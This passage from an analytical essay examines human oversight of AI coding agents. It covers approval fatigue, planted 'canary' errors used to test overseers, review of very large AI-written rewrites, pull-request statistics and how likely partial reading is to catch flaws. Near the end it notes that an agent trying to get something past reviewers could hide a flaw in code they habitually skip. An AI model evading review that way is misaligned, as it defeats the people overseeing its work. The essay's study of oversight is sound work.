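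Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse. Developers often treat users' approval as a sign that an AI system has done well. If tired people approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, training on their approvals could produce agents whose summaries are easier to skim and harder to question. The worry is reasonable, but they present it as a possibility and don't show that it has happened with coding agents.

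Anthropic's experiment supports the short-term part. The drop in refusals from 17% to 5% is consistent with fatigue, although differences between testers could also have contributed. The experiment can't test the long-term part, because each tester was observed for only one session. Mitchell and colleagues base that part mainly on research into other kinds of automation, self-reports, and early studies of AI use, including one that found less brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. None of this directly measures whether developers who supervise agents for a year become worse at spotting dangerous commands. The interview study isn't fully independent support, since Passi is an author of both papers.

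Mitchell and colleagues disagree with the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to learn their weaknesses.

Usage data give the objection some support. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes figures that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let Claude Code run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9%, compared with about 5% for new users. In an international report on managing the risks of AI agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) conclude from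 Anthropic's data that oversight "shifts in form, rather than disappears".

Experienced users seem to stop approving every step and instead intervene when something looks wrong. But more frequent interruptions don't show that they prevent harm as well as they did when approving each step. Someone who no longer sees prompts has to interrupt the agent to correct it, so interruptions would rise even if people paid no more attention than before. Many interruptions are probably about an agent taking a poor approach to the task, which has little to do with safety. And a command that deletes files can finish before anyone has time to stop it.

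### Planting errors to check attention

Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, which they call "canaries", in an agent's output to check whether the overseer is still paying attention. If an overseer misses one, the employer could give them a break, move them to another task or retrain them. Anthropic's experiment was in effect such a test, with one canary for each of 1,053 people.

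This is a more useful measure than the approval rate or the time someone spends on each prompt. A planted command also has an advantage over a planted contract clause, because a consumer who takes the clause for a joke may still click "agree", but an overseer who suspects a test should refuse the command anyway. An employer can also act on the result, for example by retraining the overseer, whereas nobody retrains consumers who accept a planted clause.

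A single canary, or planted error, is weak evidence about any one person, though. Someone who catches half of all planted errors has a one-in-eight chance of missing three in a row. If a person sees 100 prompts a day and one in every 100 is a canary, testing them ten times would take two working weeks.

The canaries might also make people read more carefully, because prompts that deserve refusal would be less rare. If one real prompt in 100 deserves refusal, adding one planted prompt per 100 would roughly double the number people should refuse. But people might also block more harmless commands, as the players of Wauters' game did.

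Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that canaries are a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge people's performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim for it. Overseers whose jobs depended on catching canaries would learn what the planted commands usually look like. They could then score well by watching for those and still approve a real command whose danger is hidden in a script.

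## Reviewing long code changes written by AI

A permission prompt usually takes a few seconds to read. But the code an agent writes during a task can be much longer than any privacy policy, and somebody has to decide whether it goes into the product. When GitHub rewrote the software behind its Copilot agent in 2026, the new code ran to more than 800,000 lines, which would take one person about 2,000 hours to read.

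### How a change gets into a project

GitHub is a website where millions of programmers store code and work on it together. A programmer who wants to change a project opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before it becomes part of the project. Its page shows every line the change adds or deletes. Automated tests usually run, and reviewers can comment on particular lines, ask for changes or approve the pull request. Somebody then either merges it, which adds the change to the project, or closes it without adding the change.

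Code review was often quick even before programmers used AI agents. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research on human programmers, which found short discussions, few reviewers and fast approvals. Besides looking for faults, reviewers learn how the code works and ask for clearer names or a better structure, so that the next person can understand it.

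### Reading 800,000 lines

The Copilot runtime is the program that runs the agent's sessions and tools and sends its requests to a language model. GitHub moved it from the programming language TypeScript to Rust in about 14.5 weeks. Stephen Toub, an engineer at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, directed most of the work, and coding agents wrote most of the code. Toub (2026) says in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents.

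Review time can be estimated by dividing the number of lines of code by a reviewing speed, just as McDonald and Cranor divided the number of words in privacy policies by a reading speed. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) gave professional programmers up to ten minutes to review files of about 77 lines, or roughly 460 lines an hour. This is the pace the time limit allowed for, not a measured speed, and the researchers had simplified the files to fit the limit. Real code depends on other files that a reviewer may have to look up, so 400 lines an hour is a reasonable round number, though probably too fast for difficult code.

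reading time = 800,000 lines ÷ 400 lines per hour = 2,000 hours

An engineer working 40 hours a week has 580 hours over the 14.5-week project. If they spent all of those hours reading, they would get through 232,000 lines, or 29% of the total. To finish, they would have to read nearly 1,400 lines an hour, or 23 a minute.

Toub had even less than 580 hours. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports Toub's own estimate of about $120,000 for the use of language models and roughly three weeks of working time. Three weeks is 120 hours, enough to read 48,000 lines, or 6%, if Toub did nothing else.

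Toub's colleagues also reviewed the work. Reading all of it would have taken 2,000 hours, which is about a year of work for one person or 14.5 weeks for four people reading full time. Toub thinks the rewrite would have taken a whole team a year or two without agents, so GitHub could have had people read every line and still saved a lot of labour. But the reading would have taken about 17 times as long as everything Toub did on the project. No one read all the code, according to *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026), which has a section headed "No Human Read All 800,000 Lines of Rust".

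InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the team split the work into 128 pull requests. Nearly two arrived every working day. If these contained all the new code, they averaged 6,250 lines each, which would take almost 16 hours to read.

An earlier experiment at Microsoft produced much smaller changes. Over ten months, an agent opened 878 pull requests in dotnet/runtime, one of the company's most closely scrutinised projects. Maintainers merged 535 of them, which added about 95,000 lines in total, an average of just under 180 per pull request. A reviewer can read 180 lines in under half an hour, and all 95,000 in about 240 hours.

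### How the team checked the code instead

GitHub relied mainly on tests that it already had. In *Making the migration affordable*, Downie (2026) describes how the team ran its end-to-end tests against the new code throughout the project. An end-to-end test runs the whole program much as a user would and checks the result. These tests checked for the old program's behavior, so the new program had to match it to pass. They also predated the new code, so the agents hadn't written both the code and the tests.

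The team replaced one component at a time instead of switching to a finished new program at the end. It put out 135 releases along the way, according to Engineer's Codex. If a release caused trouble, the team had only a few recent changes to search for the cause, though with this approach users may be the first to run into faults.

Other large rewrites have used similar checks. Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, moved from the language Zig to Rust in July 2026 or shortly before, and agents ported about 535,000 lines in 11 days. Willison (2026) asks how anyone can review the pull request, which added more than a million lines. Someone reading day and night for all 11 days would have covered about a tenth of it. Willison points to Bun's test suite, which had a million assertions that each check one expected result, and to reviewers who set out to find fault with the code. Willison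 adds that when something went wrong, the developers corrected the process that generated the code instead of patching the code by hand.

An agent that misunderstands how Rust handles text may repeat the mistake in hundreds of files. A person who finds it once can change the agent's instructions and have it redo the affected files, which saves a lot of reading.

### What the records of pull requests show

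Most agents' pull requests are far smaller than these rewrites. Two studies from 2026 looked at how people handle agents' pull requests, using AIDev, a collection of them from public projects on GitHub. The main sample has 33,596 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, in 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars each (a star is GitHub's version of a bookmark).

*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) found that 57.7% of merged pull requests were merged within six minutes of being opened. Among those that received no review or comment, the share was 80%. Those that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours to merge.

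Duma and colleagues compared AI agents' pull requests with human-written ones in the same projects. The agents' pull requests had a recorded review slightly more often (71% against 65%). But people were the only reviewers for 8% of the agents' reviewed pull requests, compared with 25% of the human-written ones. In both groups, most reviews were done by AI systems, either alone or with people.

The 8% figure understates how often humans reviewed agents' work. The table gives shares of all pull requests, calculated from the study's counts.

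| | Written by agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Reviewed only by AI | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Reviewed only by people | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Reviewed by both | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |

At least one person helped review about 30% of the changes, regardless of who had written them, but how often an AI reviewer also took part depended on the author.

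When people took part in reviews, about a quarter of their comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI system, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. Not counting these instructions or commands to other automated tools, the people who reviewed a change together left an average of 1.4 comments if an agent wrote it and 2.4 if a human did. An instruction to an agent can still follow from careful reading, since a reviewer who would once have explained a problem to a colleague may now tell the agent to fix it.

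### Why the figures seem to disagree

The studies differ considerably on how much discussion agents' changes draw. Duma and colleagues report that 71% of these changes had a review in one comparison and 38.6% in another, while Russo reports 24.2%.

Russo's 24.2% includes only formal reviews, submitted by people or programs through GitHub's review function. When Russo counts any review or comment from an account other than the author's, the figure rises to 39.7%. That is close to the 38.6% that Duma and colleagues found for the same 33,596 pull requests, so they probably counted ordinary comments too.

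The 71% covers only projects for which the dataset also had human-written changes. For the rest of the agents' pull requests, the rate works out to about 26%. Many of those may belong to projects with a single active developer, who has nobody to ask for a review.

Russo also found that agents' changes were about three times as likely as human-written ones to be merged within two minutes without any recorded review or comment. This is compatible with the similar review rates in the table, because a human-written change may wait for hours and still get no review, while a developer who has just watched an agent finish can merge its work at once. The two studies also used different samples of projects and human-written changes.

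Averages across thousands of projects hide how much the projects differ. About two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests stayed open came from differences between projects, even after Russo accounted for factors such as the size of the change and which agent wrote it. Some projects merge agents' work almost automatically, while others leave it open longer.

Someone may have read the code even when no review was recorded. Three of the five agents in the data, including Codex and Claude Code, submit changes from the developer's own account, and that developer may have read every line beforehand. Many small fixes contain no more than 40 lines, which take six minutes to read at 400 lines an hour. Some of the fast merges were probably automatic, but the records don't show which.

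A recorded review isn't strong evidence that someone read the code, either. Duma and colleagues put "lgtm", short for "looks good to me", in the same category as a detailed criticism of the design, and a developer can approve code on GitHub without reading it. Developers can also read code without leaving any trace there. This makes the review rate harder to interpret than the opening rate of a privacy policy, which at least sets an upper limit on how many people read the policy.

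The data are also more than a year old. Agents now write longer and better changes, so people have more to read and more reason to skip it.

### Eye tracking with code labelled as AI-written

Khojah and colleagues used eye tracking to find out whether programmers read code differently when they think an AI system wrote it. They recruited 32 practitioners from 20 organisations in two European countries, with an average of seven years in the industry. Each practitioner reviewed four Python files, presented as pull requests, and had up to ten minutes per file.

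People had written all of the code. The researchers took it from two popular projects, using versions that predated ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, and added faults and examples of poor style. In two of the four files, they labelled certain passages as generated by an invented tool, CodeForgeAI, and included the date and the prompt. They varied which files had labels, so some participants saw a passage with a label and others saw it without one. Any difference therefore came from the label, not the quality of the code.

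Participants spent longer looking at passages with the label, up to 60% longer for more complex code. Their thoroughness, judged by the length of their eyes' jumps, didn't change. Short jumps suggest close reading and long ones suggest scanning. In interviews, 20 of the 32 said they had applied the same criteria to all the code. The other 12 said they had changed theirs, for example by paying more attention to whether the logic was correct. Fourteen used the prompt to help them judge the code.

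The extra time suggests that some programmers are more careful when they believe a machine wrote the code. But the label also highlighted the passage and added a prompt to compare it with, and either could have kept people looking longer, whatever they thought of AI. A control passage with a highlighted note about a human author would have helped separate these explanations.

It is also unclear whether the extra time helped, because the researchers didn't measure how many of the planted faults people found. They told participants in advance that their performance wouldn't be assessed. Khojah and colleagues do cite an earlier study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more faults, but those people may have looked longer because they had already noticed a problem.

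The short files and the explicit task probably matter more for long rewrites than the label does. Participants only had to review, and they had enough time to do it properly. A 6,250-line pull request is equivalent to 81 such files, which would take an engineer more than 13 hours to review at ten minutes each, with another pull request due the same day. If suspicion also made people 60% slower than 400 lines an hour, reading all of GitHub's new code would take 3,200 hours.

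People shown a short privacy policy directly also read a much larger share of it than people who saw a long one. The experiment with programmers shows that they can read AI-written code closely in favourable conditions, but not whether they would keep doing so for thousands of lines while also doing their own work.

The files also came without tests. Khojah and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Bertram and colleagues in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when they thought a change was automated. In practice, reviewers of AI-written code may well do the same, which is sensible if the tests are good.

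### What partial reading can catch

Reading part of a long change can still be worthwhile. How worthwhile depends on how many flaws the code contains.

Suppose a reviewer reads a randomly chosen share *f* of the code and recognises any flaw in that part. The chance of finding one particular flaw is then *f*, and the chance of missing it is 1 − *f*. If the code contains *k* flaws in places that have nothing to do with each other, the chance of missing all of them is 1 − *f* multiplied by itself *k* times. Therefore:

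chance of finding at least one flaw = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

If a reviewer reads 10% of code that has ten randomly placed flaws, the chance that the part read contains at least one flaw is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The table gives other cases, including the 6% that Toub could have read in three weeks and the 29% that one engineer could have read in 14.5 weeks.

| Share read | One flaw | Ten flaws | Fifty flaws |
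|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 6% | 46% | 95% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99.5% |
| 29% | 29% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Reading a random sample is a good way to find out whether the code is generally poor. If a reviewer reads a random 10% and finds no flaws, the whole change probably has fewer than about 30, because with 29 or more the reviewer would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing one. GitHub's team could have done this check by reading 80,000 lines, which would have taken 200 hours.

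Sampling is a poor way to find a particular flaw, though. If one mistake in the code deletes customers' files, a reviewer who reads 10% of the code will miss it nine times out of ten. If the code has ten flaws, that reviewer will find one on average and leave nine, unless finding one makes them read further.

The formula also requires reviewers to recognise every flaw they read, which nobody does. If they recognise half, the chance of finding a given flaw by reading 10% of the code falls from 10% to 5%, and the chance of finding at least one of ten flaws falls from 65% to 40%.

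Some flaws are hard to see because each piece of the code looks fine by itself. One function may return a distance in miles while another, thousands of lines away, treats it as kilometres. A reviewer has to read both to notice the mismatch. If they read a random 10% of the code, the chance that it includes both is about 1%.

Flaws can also cluster. If all ten are in the same file and the reviewer picks whole files at random, the chance of finding any of them is back to about 10%. A mistake that an agent repeats throughout the project is easier to catch, because the reviewer has many chances to find it and can search for the rest after finding one.

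### Choosing where to look

Most reviewers would start with the riskiest code, such as code that handles passwords or deletes data, rather than choose what to read at random. Their chance of finding any given serious flaw then depends on the share of serious flaws in the part they read. If the riskiest tenth of the code contains half of the serious flaws, a reviewer who reads that tenth has a 50% chance of finding any given one, compared with 10% if they read a random tenth.

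The same freedom can make the result worse, because a reviewer may read the beginning of every file and get tired before the end, or prefer the parts they already understand. In the study of privacy policy layouts by Xiao and colleagues, readers' attention often faded towards the end of a continuous text. If code reviewers do this too, they are much less likely to find a flaw near the bottom of a long file than you would expect from the share of the file they read.

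Someone who deliberately hides a flaw can exploit these habits. If reviewers always check the login code but never read the code for displaying dates, an attacker, or an agent trying to get something past them, can hide the flaw in the date code. A random sample is harder to evade because nobody can know in advance which lines the reviewer will read. A sensible reviewer might spend most of their time on the riskiest parts and the rest on randomly chosen lines. Random sampling doesn't help reviewers recognize a flaw that looks like ordinary code, which even someone who reads every line can miss.

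### What tests can and cannot replace

Automated tests can run after every change, and the thousandth run is as thorough as the first, whereas a tired reader has to choose which parts of the code to check. Tests are much better than a person reading 6% of the lines at checking that a rewritten program still does what the old one did, because readers would miss many faults that make a test fail at once.

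But a test checks only the situations that somebody thought to include. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes this problem in a rewrite of the system customers' programs use to reach its Claude models. Claude wrote a first version of the core code in about a week, and checking it was harder. Customers often depend on quirks of a live system that its tests don't cover, so a new version can pass every test and still break something for them.

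Anthropic therefore used the old version as a reference for the new one, and had teams of agents find and fix the differences. Comparing two programs avoids writing down every correct answer in advance. It works only for a rewrite, since a new feature has no old version to compare it with. The comparison also misses any fault that both versions share, because their answers will agree.

Even very thorough testing misses some faults. Bun's developers ran their tests with a tool that detects memory errors on every commit (each saved change to the code), and fed the program automatically generated inputs around the clock. The old version, written in Zig, still had crashes and memory leaks that they had to fix one at a time. They moved to Rust to prevent whole classes of these errors, because Rust's compiler, which turns the code into a working program, rejects many of the mistakes that cause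 them. Where the compiler's checks apply, they cover every line, including those that no test runs and no person reads.

Claude Code has used the new version of Bun since June 2026, and barely anyone noticed the change, according to a passage that Willison quotes. That is good evidence that the port didn't break anything users rely on every day, but weaker evidence that it is secure, since users wouldn't notice a security hole that nobody has tried to exploit.

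Tests also can't show whether a program does the right thing if the people who wrote them misunderstood what was needed, and they don't make the code easier to work on. Khojah and colleagues cite research in which only about 15% of the changes made in code review corrected how the software worked. Most of the rest improved its structure or documentation. A team that stops reading its code loses those improvements, and may have nobody who understands the program well enough to repair it when the agents can't.

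The tests need review as well. GitHub and Bun could rely on theirs partly because the tests came from earlier versions of the software, and people had used and corrected them over time. When an agent writes a new program and its tests together, both can contain the same misunderstanding, and the tests will still pass. Someone then has to read at least the tests, and reading a million assertions, at one per line, would take 2,500 hours.
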